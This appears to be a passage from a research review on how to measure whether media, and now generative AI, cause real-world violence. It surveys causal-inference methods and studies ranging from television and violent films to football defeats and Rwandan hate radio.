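# Measuring whether AI-generated persuasion causes real-world violence

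## What it means to say that content caused violence

Research on media effects examines how films, broadcasts and online material change what people think and do. Violence was among its first subjects. *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022) traces the work back nearly a century, to studies of the cinema. It grew quickly in the 1950s, when television reached the home and the press blamed several crimes on imitation of the screen. Generative AI, which is software that composes new text, speech or images on request, has reopened the question. Unlike a broadcast, which sends one programme to everyone in range, a chatbot writes a different reply for each user, and it can argue, advise and keep someone company for hours. Violence here means physical harm to other people.

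A message can change what people believe without changing what they do. *Scientific Impact on Socially Beneficial Behaviors*, a review of programmes meant to change behaviour, found that those aimed at knowledge, beliefs or general attitudes were among the least effective at doing so.

A message can also change conduct without changing minds. Green, Wilke and Cooper (2020), in *Countering Violence Against Women by Encouraging Disclosure*, ran film screenings in 112 villages in rural Uganda and randomly chose which villages would see dramas about domestic violence. Months later, the dramas had made no detectable difference to whether villagers thought a husband could have good grounds for hitting his wife. But women were more willing to report violence, and the chance that women in a household had suffered any over a six-month period was five percentage points lower. Green and colleagues attribute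 the fall to changed expectations of other people, since a man who thinks his neighbours will speak up has a reason to hold back, whatever he believes about his rights. Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, similarly found that a radio drama in Rwanda shifted listeners' sense of what other Rwandans do and approve of, and some of their behaviour, while hardly changing their personal beliefs. Attitudes are therefore a poor proxy for actions. The same seems to hold for AI, since Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found no correlation between its effects on attitudes and its effects on actions.

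Several steps separate a message from an attack. The content must first be available, as when a transmitter covers a village or a company offers its chatbot in a country. Someone then has to encounter it, which researchers call exposure. Exposure may change a belief (the neighbours are planning something), the belief may lead to an intention (to strike first), and the intention may lead to an act. People drop out at every step, so content can have a large effect on belief and no effect on violence. Some people also skip steps. Exposure seems to have restrained the Ugandan husbands without changing their beliefs.

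Most studies measure attitudes or intentions rather than violence. For radicalization, Wolfowicz and colleagues could pool estimates for 23 media-related risk factors where the outcome was an attitude or intention, but for only two where the outcome was involvement in violence.

### What would have happened otherwise

Content caused an act if the act would not have happened without it. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, express this with two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what a person does if exposed to the content, and Y(0) is what the same person does if not exposed. Each equals 1 if the person acts and 0 if not, so the content causes the act when Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. If a man listens to the content and then attacks, his Y(1) is known but his Y(0) is not, so his browsing history or chat log cannot by itself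 establish that the content caused the attack. Researchers can instead estimate an average effect over many people, provided they find a second group that shows how the exposed group would have behaved without the content.

On this definition, content can be one cause among several. MediaWell's *Why We Fight for Fractured Truths* (2025), a research review from a project of the Social Science Research Council, reports that scholars disagree about whether false information causes political violence directly or amplifies existing tensions. The two views are compatible when a rumour turns existing tension into a riot that would not otherwise have happened, because both the rumour and the tension then caused the riot.

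People who did not see the content are usually the wrong comparison group, because people inclined to violence look for violent material. In the observational studies that Wolfowicz and colleagues pooled, passive exposure to radical content online correlated with radical attitudes at 0.24 and with radical behaviour at 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The content may radicalize people, people who are already radical may read more of it, or some other trait may lead to both. Low self-control is a candidate, since it predicts both radicalization and encounters with such material. Statistical controls can adjust only for traits that researchers measured.

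Of the 53 studies in the review, 49 were observational. The other four were experiments, which avoid the problem by varying the content participants see. Their estimated effect was much weaker, at 0.08 of a standard deviation, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 0.19. But these experiments tested brief exposures and measured attitudes, so they don't show how months of immersion affect behaviour.

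### Accidents that stand in for experiments

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to see hate propaganda and then measure the killings that follow. Instead they look for a natural experiment, in which chance, physics or somebody else's decision determined who saw the content. One example comes from research on voting. Between 1996 and 2000, cable companies in 20 percent of American towns added the conservative Fox News Channel. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared voting across 9,256 towns. They argue that, among towns with similar populations and cable systems, which ones got the channel was largely an accident. Their argument and design together form an identification strategy, the means by which researchers claim to isolate a causal effect from other explanations. The estimand is the exact quantity they aim to measure, here the change in the Republican vote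 share caused by having the channel on cable.

The first stage is the effect of the accident on exposure. In the Fox News case, availability on cable raised the share of residents who watched at least half an hour a week by 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the controls. The reduced form is the effect of the accident on the final outcome, calculated without exposure. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points more where the channel was available. A study that estimates only the reduced form can show that a transmitter had an effect without showing that anyone listened. If it finds no effect, the reader can't tell whether the content was harmless or nobody heard it.

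Difference-in-differences compares the change in exposed places with the change in unexposed ones. This removes every fixed difference between the places, such as some towns always having been more Republican. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without Fox News, the two groups of towns would have changed by the same amount. DellaVigna and Kaplan tested this assumption by making the same comparison for years before the channel existed. The towns that later received it had not shifted toward the Republicans relative to the other towns between 1988 and 1992, or between 1992 and 1996.

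Comparing places with and without a radio station shows the station's effect only if violence would otherwise have changed in step in both. "In step" can mean by the same amount or by the same proportion, and this ambiguity is a serious difficulty in studying violence. Suppose yearly assaults rise from 2 to 4 per 10,000 people in places without a station, and from 10 to 14 in places with one. If assaults would otherwise have risen by the same amount in both, the station added 2 per 10,000. If they would have risen by the same proportion, they would have doubled to 20 in places with a station, so the station prevented 6 per 10,000. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, treat the choice of scale as a substantive assumption and report their estimates on two scales side by side.

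An instrumental variable changes people's exposure to content and affects the outcome only through that exposure. The second condition is called the exclusion restriction. Dividing the instrument's effect on the outcome (the reduced form) by its effect on exposure (the first stage) gives the effect per person whose exposure it changed. Martin and Yurukoglu used the position of news channels in the local cable line-up, which influences how much people watch them. Data cannot prove that the exclusion restriction holds, but researchers can look for violations. If channel positions merely followed local taste, they would also predict what satellite subscribers in the same area watch, and Martin and Yurukoglu found that they did not. The restriction is harder to defend in studies of violence, because villages that easily receive a radio signal may also be easier for a militia to reach.

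Even with a valid instrument, researchers can estimate the effect of exposure only for people whose exposure the instrument changed, whom econometricians call compliers. The estimate therefore leaves out people who would seek out extremist material regardless, and they may be especially likely to commit violence.

A spillover is an effect on someone who was not exposed, passed on by someone who was, as when a listener repeats a rumour at the market or recruits a cousin. Spillovers inside the area that a signal covers add to the reduced form, and dividing by the number of new listeners then attributes to those listeners acts that others committed. Spillovers that cross the border of the area raise violence in the comparison group and shrink the measured difference. People in the comparison group may also tune in themselves. Paluck's drama aired nationally, so she asked the control communities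 to wait a year before listening and promised them the cassettes afterwards. Anyone who listened early would have made the effect look smaller than it was.

### The persuasion rate

Effects from different studies are hard to compare when one message reached a tenth of its audience and another reached everybody. DellaVigna and Kaplan proposed a common measure, the persuasion rate: the share of people who change their behaviour because of a message, among those who receive it and would not otherwise have acted. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, give the general formula:

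f = (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

T is the group with access and C is the group without. In each group, y is the share who act, e is the share exposed, and y0 is the share who would act if nobody were exposed.

In an invented example, a good radio signal raises the share of adults who listen from 20% to 60%, and the share who take part in attacks from 4% to 5%. The first stage is 40 percentage points and the reduced form is 1 point, so the effect per listener is 1/40, or 2.5 points. Since 20% of adults listen even without the good signal, the station already accounts for half a point (20% of 2.5) of the 4%. Subtracting that gives a y0, the participation rate if nobody listened, of 3.5%. Then f = 0.025 / 0.965, or about 2.6%, which means that about 26 of every thousand listeners who would otherwise have stayed out of the attacks join in.

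In voting studies, the last factor of the formula can greatly increase the persuasion rate. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of a mailing that reaches 10% of voters and raises turnout by one point in a population where 80% would vote anyway, which gives a persuasion rate of 50%. For violence, the factor is close to 1 because almost everyone is peaceful to begin with, so f is little more than the effect per listener. DellaVigna and Gentzkow also warn that the rate varies with the message, the sender's incentives and what the audience already believed, so a rate measured for votes is no guide to the rate for killings.

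The persuasion rate can be low even when the attributable share, the fraction of all violent acts that would not have happened without the exposure, is large. In the invented case, 5% of adults take part where the signal is good and 3.5% would have done so without listening, so the station accounts for 1.5 of those 5 points, or 30% of the participants. Jun and Lee distinguish a forward rate, which is the persuasion rate, from a backward rate, which is the share of exposed participants who would not have acted without the exposure. If listeners otherwise resemble everyone else, 6% of them take part and the station accounts for 2.5 of those 6 points, a backward rate of about 42%. Courts and journalists usually want the backward rate, but experiments on persuasion more often report something close to the forward rate.

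All these figures depend on who counts as exposed. When DellaVigna and Kaplan counted people who recalled watching Fox News in the past week, the channel had persuaded 3 to 8% of the viewers who were not already voting Republican. When they counted only people whose viewing diaries showed a full half-hour, the range was 11 to 28%, because the same number of votes was divided among fewer viewers.

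Jun and Lee raise a more basic objection, which is that the formula multiplies two factors that describe different groups. The first describes compliers, who in the invented case are the 40% of adults who listen only because the signal is good, and the second describes the whole population. Their product is therefore generally not the persuasion rate of any group, and it often overstates the true rate, according to the abstract of the published version of *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*. In an Italian voting example, *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) gets about 17% from the formula and concludes that this figure is not valid for any meaningful group.

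For rare acts this mismatch matters little, since the second factor is near 1 whichever group it describes. The difference between the compliers and everyone else matters more. Jun and Lee derive limits for the persuasion rate of the whole population, which in the invented case are 1.0% and 45%. The upper limit is so high because 40% of adults never listen even with a good signal, and the data can't rule out that all of them would have joined the attacks if they had listened. Both limits also assume that the message deters nobody from violence. If it does deter some listeners, the study measures only the net effect, which is the number of people the message persuaded minus the number it deterred.

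### Three routes from an AI system to an act

Despite its name, the "persuasion rate" can count acts that did not involve a change of mind. This matters for AI because a chatbot can affect violence without persuading anyone. It can persuade someone that violence is justified, but it can also help a person who has already decided to attack, by finding an address or explaining a weapon. That help makes the attack more likely to happen or to succeed. Chatbots also take up time that people might otherwise spend out on the street, whatever the conversation is about. This time displacement may well reduce violence, though it could increase it if the person would otherwise have spent those hours with friends who would have calmed them down.

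A single estimate of how violence changes when people gain or lose access to a system combines all the ways the system causes or prevents violence. If, over a year, a system persuades two people to commit assault, helps a third do so, and keeps home three others who would have got into fights, the measured effect is zero even though the system persuaded two people.

Access to an AI product changes people's know-how and use of time along with their beliefs. A government deciding whether to permit the product may want the total effect, but a developer deciding what a model may say needs the effect of the content alone. Access is a bad instrument for estimating that effect because the changes in know-how and use of time violate the exclusion restriction. A well-designed study can hold such factors constant. Paluck's control communities listened to a different radio drama, about health, in the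 same kind of monthly gathering, so both groups spent the same hours in similar company and only the content differed. An outage removes the arguments, the practical help and the time spent using the product all at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the content.

### Counting violence

Serious violence is rare. Suppose that one person in 100,000 commits a certain kind of attack in a year. An experiment that followed 10,000 people for a year would most likely record no attacks in either group, even if the content doubled the risk. Its statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists, would be close to zero, and a finding of "no effect" would carry almost no information. This is one reason why experiments measure attitudes instead of violence, and why studies of actual violence use data from whole towns, counties or countries.

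Much violence also goes unreported. When Green and colleagues asked rural Ugandans what they would do if a cousin had been severely beaten, fewer than one in five were willing to tell the police. Underreporting that stays constant lowers the count but leaves comparisons between groups roughly intact. Comparisons can mislead when the exposure changes reporting as well as violence. The Ugandan films made women more willing to report violence while violence itself was falling, so researchers relying on police files might have concluded that the campaign increased violence. Green and colleagues instead used household interviews, which they presented as unrelated to the films so that villagers would not feel obliged to give the approved answers.

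Classification also introduces errors, because a researcher counting political attacks has to decide which attacks were political. MediaWell notes that perpetrators of mass shootings act on such varied political and personal motives that the boundaries of the category are unclear.

Police files record the place and date of an offence, but seldom what the offender had been watching, reading or typing. A researcher may know how many assaults a county had and how many of its residents could receive a station, but not whether any of the assailants tuned in.

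## Television and film, 1974 to 2011

The sociologist David Phillips tried to detect the media's influence from the dates of deaths alone. In *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide*, Phillips (1974) listed suicides that the *New York Times* had reported on its front page between 1947 and 1967, then checked whether more Americans than expected died by suicide soon afterwards. He calculated the expected number by averaging the figures for the same month one year earlier and one year later, which removes the effect of the season and of any steady trend. For example, Daniel Burros, a Ku Klux Klan leader, died by suicide at the start of November 1965 after newspapers revealed his Jewish background. The country had 1,710 suicides that month, 58 more than the average of 1,652 for November 1964 (1,639) and November 1966 (1,665).

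Suicides exceeded the expected number after 26 of 33 stories. If the stories had no effect, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries. The excess averaged about 58 deaths per story over the month of publication and the month after it. It was larger when the *New York Daily News* also put the story on its front page. Suicides in Britain rose by an average of 13.5% after the two stories that made the front page of London's *Daily Mirror*, and fell slightly after those that did not. Phillips also considered whether grief could explain the pattern, in which case suicides should jump when a president dies. They rose after five of eight presidential deaths, which is close to what chance would produce.

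In 1967, Motto had tested whether suicides fall when newspapers are on strike, and found no fall in seven cities. The test was weak, because radio and television kept running and a single city has few suicides in any one month. But a strike has the advantage over a front-page story of removing the news for reasons unrelated to suicide. Editors choose their front pages, and the national mood or a recession may influence both their choices and the suicide rate. In an analysis that extended the series to 1977 and controlled for the season, war and the length of unemployment, front-page stories in general no longer had a significant link to national suicides.

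Phillips (1983), in *Impact of Mass Media Violence on US Homicides*, applied the same approach to killings. Homicides in the United States rose by 12.46% immediately after heavyweight championship fights between 1973 and 1978, and the rise was greatest after the most heavily publicized fights. He corrected for long-term trends and the season, and tested four alternative explanations. Because people all over the country could follow a title fight, the main comparison was between dates. The result therefore depended on correctly predicting how many homicides would have occurred on those days without a fight.

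Baron and Reiss (1985) argued that Phillips's methods could not support such a prediction. They reanalysed the prizefights and a set of television news stories about suicide, and concluded that the apparent imitation came from the mortality data, the timing of the events and the statistical methods. Deaths peak at weekends and on some holidays, and sports and broadcasting schedules also follow the calendar. If fights tend to take place a few days before a peak in homicides, homicides will rise after fights even if watching them has no effect. A researcher can check for this by pretending that each fight took place on the same date in another year and seeing whether homicides still seem to rise, in which case the calendar is responsible.

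The rise in homicides was also puzzling because it came on the third day after a fight. A researcher who checks ten separate days, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has about a 40% chance of at least one. Phillips had already found a three-day lag in fatal car crashes after suicide stories, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but he had no theory to explain the delay. According to Marsden's *Operationalising Memetics*, Baron and Reiss objected that without a credible theory of imitation, results like these can be reinterpreted after the fact. Marsden adds that Phillips drew conclusions about individuals from population totals.

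Phillips and Bollen (1985) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Same Time, Last Year*, using the subtitle to accuse the critics of "selective data dredging for negative findings". Miller, Heath and colleagues (1991), in *Imitative Violence in the Real World*, reanalysed the fight data with simpler and deliberately conservative methods and concluded that the rise in homicides was not an artifact. The rise may well have been real, but the design cannot show whether it came from imitation, gambling losses or drinking. Work on suicide had similar limits. *The impact of suicide in television movies* (1986) reports that suicide attempts by teenagers in the New York area averaged 14 in the two weeks before each of four television films about suicide and 22 in the two weeks after. There were only four broadcasts, all in one autumn and winter, so other factors could easily explain the increase.

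### The arrival of television

Television reached different places at different times, so researchers could compare people with and without it in the same year. In the United States, some places received signals in the mid-1940s and others a decade later. Much of the delay occurred because the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new stations from 1948 to 1952 while it reorganized the broadcast spectrum.

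*Impact of the Introduction of Television on Crime in the United States* (Hennigan, Heath and colleagues, 1982) compared places where television arrived in 1951 with places where it arrived in 1955. If television increases a crime, that crime should rise around 1951 in the early places but not in the late places, which should catch up around 1955. The study found this pattern for larceny (theft without force or a break-in) at both dates, in both state and city data. It found no consistent effect on violent crime, burglary or car theft.

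A staggered start like this is stronger evidence than a national trend because it helps separate television's effect from that of other changes. American incomes, cities and families all changed in the 1950s, and any of these changes could have raised crime nationally. But national changes affect early and late places alike, so they cannot explain a difference between them. Any other explanation for the rise in larceny needs a cause that arrived in the early places around 1951 and in the late places around 1955. One such match could be a coincidence, but two are much harder to dismiss. The method still assumes that, without television, crime would have followed parallel trends in both groups. The freeze makes this assumption more plausible because the commission did not choose its dates with crime in mind.

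The larceny result is also a reason not to assume that viewers copy what they see. Crime shows of the period portrayed larceny much less often than violence, yet larceny was the crime that rose. Hennigan and colleagues tentatively blamed the advertising and the comfortable households on screen, which may have left poorer viewers feeling deprived. Their null result for violence does not rule out a delayed effect on children. The adults committing assaults in the early 1950s had grown up without television, and any effect on children would take another ten or fifteen years to appear in the crime statistics.

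In an article for The Public Interest (1993), the psychiatrist Brandon Centerwall studied that delayed effect by comparing countries. South Africa had no television until 1975 because its Afrikaner leaders feared that imported British and American programmes would favour the English-speaking community. Between 1945 and 1974, the homicide rate rose by 93% among white Americans and by 92% in Canada, but fell by 7% among white South Africans. Homicide in North America doubled ten to fifteen years after television arrived, about when the first children to grow up with it reached adulthood. Centerwall concluded that without television the United States would have 10,000 fewer homicides a year and half as much violent crime.

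Centerwall ruled out economic growth, since incomes had risen strongly in all three countries, and civil unrest, since Canada had much less of it than the United States. But he had only three national trends to compare, and white South Africans under apartheid differed from Canadians in many ways besides access to television. He also noted that within the United States, cities got television before the countryside, and white households bought sets about five years before minority households. In each case, homicide rose first in the group that had television first. These differences in timing are less useful than the licence freeze because they follow wealth and urbanization, which can affect homicide independently of television.

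Critics often objected that television's measured effect on aggression is too small to double the murder rate. Centerwall replied with a statistical argument. In the mid-1950s about one American in 20,000 committed murder each year. His argument assumes that aggressiveness follows a bell curve and that murderers are the people beyond some extreme point on it. If television moves 8% of the population from below the old average to above it, the curve shifts by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the share beyond the extreme point rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 9,000. The arithmetic is correct, and it explains why a small average effect need not mean a small effect on killings. But the argument holds only if television shifts the most dangerous people as much as everyone else, and if murder is an extreme form of the same trait that researchers measure when they observe children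 in playgrounds.

The playground evidence came partly from a remote Canadian town that had no television until 1973 because of poor reception. Tannis Williams and colleagues observed 45 young children there and in two similar towns that already had television. According to Centerwall, physical aggression rose by 160% over the next two years among the children in the first town and did not change in the other two. The observers did not know the purpose of the study. Reception is a good source of accidental variation, but only one town gained television, so a new teacher or a couple of disruptive pupils could have produced much of the difference.

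Reason's *TV or Not TV?* (1993) made the more basic criticism that Centerwall's study "does not even examine the issue" of television violence. Centerwall measured the effect of having television at all. Television includes news, advertisements and comedies as well as violent programmes, and it changes how families spend their evenings. Even if his estimate were right, it would not show that less violent programmes would mean fewer murders.

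The economist Steven Levitt and the journalist Stephen Dubner returned to the freeze in their Freakonomics books. Cities that got television early and cities that got it late had similar rates of violent crime beforehand, but by 1970 the rate was twice as high in the early cities. Because many of the early cities were large, and large cities had other troubles in the 1960s, Levitt and Dubner also compared people of different ages within the same city, some of whom had spent more of their childhood with television. This comparison removes the influence of anything that affected a whole city equally. Each extra year of television before the age of 15 was associated with 2% more arrests for violent crime later in life and a larger increase, 4%, for property crime. This is consistent with the null result for violence in the 1950s, because the people compared were still children then. But it too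 is an effect of television as a whole.

### Violent films at the weekend

*Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (Dahl and DellaVigna, 2009) isolated violent content from the medium by using changes in which films American cinemas were showing. On some weekends between 1995 and 2004, 12 million people saw a strongly violent film, and on others almost nobody did. Dahl and DellaVigna classed films using scores from kids-in-mind.com, where trained volunteers rate the violence in each film from 0 to 10. Films rated 8 to 10 counted as strongly violent (*Hannibal*), 5 to 7 as mildly violent (*Spider-Man*) and 0 to 4 as nonviolent (*Runaway Bride*). They estimated daily audiences by dividing box-office takings by the average ticket price.

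Their crime data came from an FBI system that records the date and hour of each reported offence. It gave them 2.3 million assaults, including threats of bodily harm, over 1,563 Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays. They counted assaults between midnight and 6 a.m. with the previous day, to match them to the films of that evening. The basic equation is:

ln V = βv·Av + βm·Am + βn·An + controls

V is the number of assaults on a given day, and Av, Am and An are the audiences, in millions, for strongly violent, mildly violent and nonviolent films. Because the equation uses the logarithm of V, each β is roughly the percentage change in assaults per extra million viewers, so a β of −0.01 means about 1% fewer assaults.

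With controls only for the year, a million extra viewers of strongly violent films were associated with 3.2% more assaults. But nonviolent films seemed to increase assaults too, which suggests that another factor was involved. Studios release their biggest films in summer and around holidays, when assaults are also common. When Dahl and DellaVigna also controlled for the day of the week, the month, each day of the year and a long list of holidays, violent films were associated with fewer assaults. Rain could still bias the results, since it can send people to the cinema and keep them off the streets, so they added controls for the weather and for big television events such as the Super Bowl.

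They also used an instrumental variable, the audience predicted from a film's takings the following weekend. A film's audience shrinks from week to week in a predictable way, so this prediction reflects the film's popularity without the influence of the current weekend's weather. Using it in place of the actual audience made the estimated fall in assaults slightly larger. They also moved each audience figure to another date in the sample with the same day of the year and day of the week. The calendar argument against Phillips makes this kind of test necessary, and the false dates showed no systematic effect.

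The estimates by time of day show when the fall occurred:

| Change in assaults per extra million viewers | 6 p.m. to midnight | Midnight to 6 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly violent films | −1.3% | −1.9% |
| Mildly violent films | −1.1% | −2.1% |
| Nonviolent films | −0.6% (not significant) | −0.6% (not significant) |

Violent films had no effect on assaults in the afternoon, when few people watch them. Dahl and DellaVigna attribute the fall in the evening to a form of time displacement they call voluntary incapacitation, in which people can hardly assault anyone because they are sitting in a cinema.

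This explanation requires violent people to be heavily over-represented at strongly violent films. A million viewers are about 1/300 of the American population, and a trip to the cinema takes up about half the hours between 6 p.m. and midnight. If violent people were no more likely than others to be in the audience, assaults would fall by only 0.17%. The observed fall of 1.3% implies that they were over-represented nearly eightfold. Heavy over-representation is plausible, since household spending diaries show that single men under 30 were about three times as likely as the average household to go to such films. Films that appealed to young men also tended to reduce assaults more than other films with the same violence rating.

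The larger fall in assaults after midnight needs another explanation, because the audience has left by then. American cinemas at the time rarely served alcohol, so a man who spends the evening at a film is likely to be more sober at 1 a.m. than one who spends it in a bar. Consistent with this, the fall was about one and a half times as large for assaults involving alcohol or drugs as for other assaults. It was two to three times as large among offenders aged 21 to 24, who can drink legally, as among those aged 17 to 20. A direct test using spending on alcohol was too imprecise to be conclusive. Sobriety can't fully explain the fall, since assaults also fell when violent films came out on video and DVD, and people can drink at home. Staying in may be enough to keep people away from fights.

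Dahl and DellaVigna found no rebound in assaults on the following Monday and Tuesday, or one to three weeks later, so the films do not seem to have merely postponed the violence. They calculate that violent films prevented 997 assaults on an average weekend, or almost 52,000 a year. This assumes that the films had the same effect nationwide as in the places in the data, which did not include the largest cities, and that without these films the audience would not have seen another film instead.

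The effect of an activity depends on what people would otherwise have been doing and on what comes with it. College football games also occupy young men for hours, but Dahl and DellaVigna cite evidence that crime rises in the host town, probably because the spectators drink. *UFC mixed martial arts fighting events appear to reduce involvement in violent crime* (Dolan, 2022) describes research in the *Journal of Health Economics* in which televised bouts and related programmes coincided with less violence, the opposite of Phillips's result.

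### Why the laboratory gives the opposite answer

In laboratory experiments, people who watch a violent clip behave more aggressively immediately afterwards than people who watch a nonviolent one. *Influence of Media Violence on Youth*, a review of this research, describes the findings as consistent across methods and types of media. These findings can be correct even though violent films reduce assaults on the night they are shown, because the experiments compare a violent film with a nonviolent one, whereas Dahl and DellaVigna compared a violent film with whatever the audience would have done instead, which for some was drinking in a bar.

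Dahl and DellaVigna express this in a model where α is the violence that follows from seeing the film and σ is the violence that follows from the evening it replaces. The effect in the field is α − σ, averaged over the people who choose to go. It is negative whenever the alternative is more dangerous than the film, even if the film arouses its viewers. Laboratory experiments leave out σ because every participant watches something. Participants also don't choose the film, whereas violent people are overrepresented in cinema audiences for violent films. The clips used in experiments usually show five to ten minutes of extreme violence without the rest of the story.

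The cinema data offer weak evidence of the laboratory effect. Strongly violent films attract more young men than mildly violent ones, so through time displacement alone they should prevent more assaults. Dahl and DellaVigna estimated how many more from the share of young men among the people rating each film on the Internet Movie Database. By this estimate, a million viewers of strongly violent films should reduce assaults after midnight by 3.1%, but assaults fell by only 1.9%. The 1.2-point difference may be violence that the films provoked. This estimate is tentative because its p-value is 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and because it assumes that violent people choose films in the same way as young men who rate films online. Dahl and DellaVigna also offer another explanation, that a man may see a mildly violent film with his girlfriend and a strongly violent one with his drinking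 companions.

The two comparisons have different policy implications. If a government closed cinemas to violent films for a weekend, assaults would probably rise, because some of the audience would go drinking. If studios made the same films less bloody but equally popular, assaults might fall. Neither comparison measures the effect of growing up with violent films. Dahl and DellaVigna's design compares weekends, and a man who has watched violent films for twenty years has the same history whether or not *Hannibal* is showing that weekend. If such films slowly made the whole country more violent, the effect would be present on every date, and the controls for the year would absorb much of it. The design would also miss a rare viewer who copied a killing, because one case is undetectable among the roughly 1,450 assaults on an average day in the data. Homicides were too few to give a significant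 result on their own.

To study long-run effects, researchers have mostly had to follow individuals. *Influence of Media Violence on Youth* cites large studies that link frequent exposure in childhood to later aggression, including assault and spouse abuse. Eron and Huesmann followed 875 children in one American county and found that those who watched more television at age eight had been convicted of more serious crimes by age 30. Centerwall reports that this held after they controlled for early aggressiveness, intelligence and social class. But the amount each child watched was not random, and the controls may have missed other differences between households, such as how closely parents supervised their children. Researchers can also disagree about what the same data show. A team working for the broadcaster NBC observed about 2,400 schoolchildren for up to three years and reported no effect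 of television violence, while Centerwall writes that independent investigators found an increase of about 5% in aggression in the same data.

### Unexpected defeats and family violence

Broadcasts can also lead to violence without showing anything that viewers might imitate. In *Family Violence and Football*, David Card and Gordon Dahl (2011) examined police reports from Sundays in the American professional football season. They used bookmakers' pre-game predictions of the winning margin to separate defeats that fans expected from those that surprised them. When the local team lost a game it had been favoured to win by four points or more, violence by men against wives and girlfriends at home rose by about 10%. Defeats in games expected to be close had little effect, as did surprise victories.

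This is an unusually clean natural experiment. The point spread already reflects what people know about the teams, so whether a strong favourite then wins or loses is largely a matter of chance. Time displacement cannot explain the rise in violence, since a game lasts about as long whether the local team wins or loses. The difference is the disappointment, and Card and Dahl accordingly describe these losses as emotional cues. The rise was concentrated around the end of the game, when viewers learned the result.

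No one in the broadcast argues for hitting a partner, and the game would have been just as rough if the favourite had won. Arguments over the television are also an unlikely explanation, since *Televised NFL Games, the Family, and Domestic Violence* (2012) describes conflicts about televised sport as infrequent and generally low-key.

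## Hate radio in Rwanda, 2007 to 2018

During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) urged its listeners to kill members of an ethnic minority. The films and football games in the American studies contained no calls to violence.

Rwanda had a Hutu majority and a Tutsi minority of about 10%. Tutsis had once been the ruling elite, but after independence from Belgium in 1962 Hutu politicians ran a one-party state. In 1990 a rebel army of Tutsi refugees, the Rwandan Patriotic Front, invaded from Uganda. On 6 April 1994, eight months after the two sides signed a peace agreement, attackers shot down the president's plane. Hutu extremists took over the government and organized the killing of at least 500,000 Tutsis, along with many moderate Hutus, before the rebels won the war in July. Militias probably did most of the killing, but hundreds of thousands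 of civilians took part, often attacking people from their own village.

Hutu hardliners launched RTLM in July 1993. It offered popular music, phone-ins and gossip, and soon had more listeners than any other station in the country. Its presenters called Tutsis *inyenzi* (cockroaches) and accused them of conspiring with the rebels. After 6 April 1994 they called for Tutsis to die, and sometimes read out names, hiding places and the licence plates of people trying to escape.

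An international tribunal convicted two of the radio station's founders, Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, in 2003. Appeal judges set aside the findings that rested on conduct before 1994, which lay outside the tribunal's jurisdiction (ICTR, *Summary of Judgement, Nahimana et al. v. The Prosecutor*, 2007). Nahimana's conviction over broadcasts after 6 April 1994 stood because he had not punished the journalists responsible (*ICTR/Weekly Summary*, 2007). The judges did not have to estimate how many killings would have happened without the station.

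### The "radio machete"

Many observers thought the number was large. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations peacekeepers in Rwanda, compared radio there to the voice of God. The journalist Samantha Power wrote that killers often carried a machete in one hand and a radio in the other. The political scientist Scott Straus challenged this view in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007) and summarized the evidence in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*.

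Killing took place across the country, but RTLM probably did not reach all of it. A radio technician told the tribunal that the station had a 100-watt transmitter in the capital, Kigali, and a weaker one on Mount Muhe in the west. Because the exact range was unknown, Straus compared four possible ranges with the dates on which violence began in about two-thirds of Rwanda's 145 communes (local districts). None of the four matched the dates well. In most of the area the technician described, killing started early, but it started just as early in many places outside that area. Killing could therefore begin without RTLM, though the station may still have influenced people who could hear it.

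Straus assumed that mountainous regions had poor reception, and noted that killing began early in the highest ones. But these were in the west and north-west, where the Mount Muhe transmitter stood, so some may have had good reception, which weakens this part of the comparison.

Straus also analysed 34 transcripts of the station's broadcasts. Most of the killing happened between 6 April and early May, whereas the most inflammatory surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onwards, too late to have caused it. However, only 4 of the 34 are known to come from that first month, so the transcripts provide little evidence of what listeners heard at the time. The tribunal listed about ten cases in which attacks followed a broadcast that named a person or place. Straus points out that even 200 such cases would be a tiny fraction of the attacks.

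Finally, he surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators, chosen at random in 15 prisons in 2002. None named radio as the main reason for taking part. When asked directly whether radio had led them to join the attacks, 15% of the 176 who answered said yes. Most said they were recruited in person by an official, a local notable or a group of violent men going from house to house. Those who said that radio had incited them had committed more violence than the others and were more likely to have led it, though they may already have been the most extreme men before they listened.

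Convicts may lie about their motives, and even honest ones can't know what they would have done without the broadcasts. A man whose neighbour heard RTLM and then recruited him could truthfully say that radio had not led him to join. The interviews are good evidence that recruitment happened face to face, but they can't show how many recruiters acted because of the radio. Straus concluded that RTLM had "marginal and conditional effects", such as emboldening hardliners and signalling who held power, but was not the main driver of the genocide. He did not estimate how many people took part because of the broadcasts.

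### Hills between the transmitter and the village

The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott produced such an estimate in *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), using the fact that Rwanda's many hills block FM radio. Economists have since applied the same approach to radio and television in other countries.

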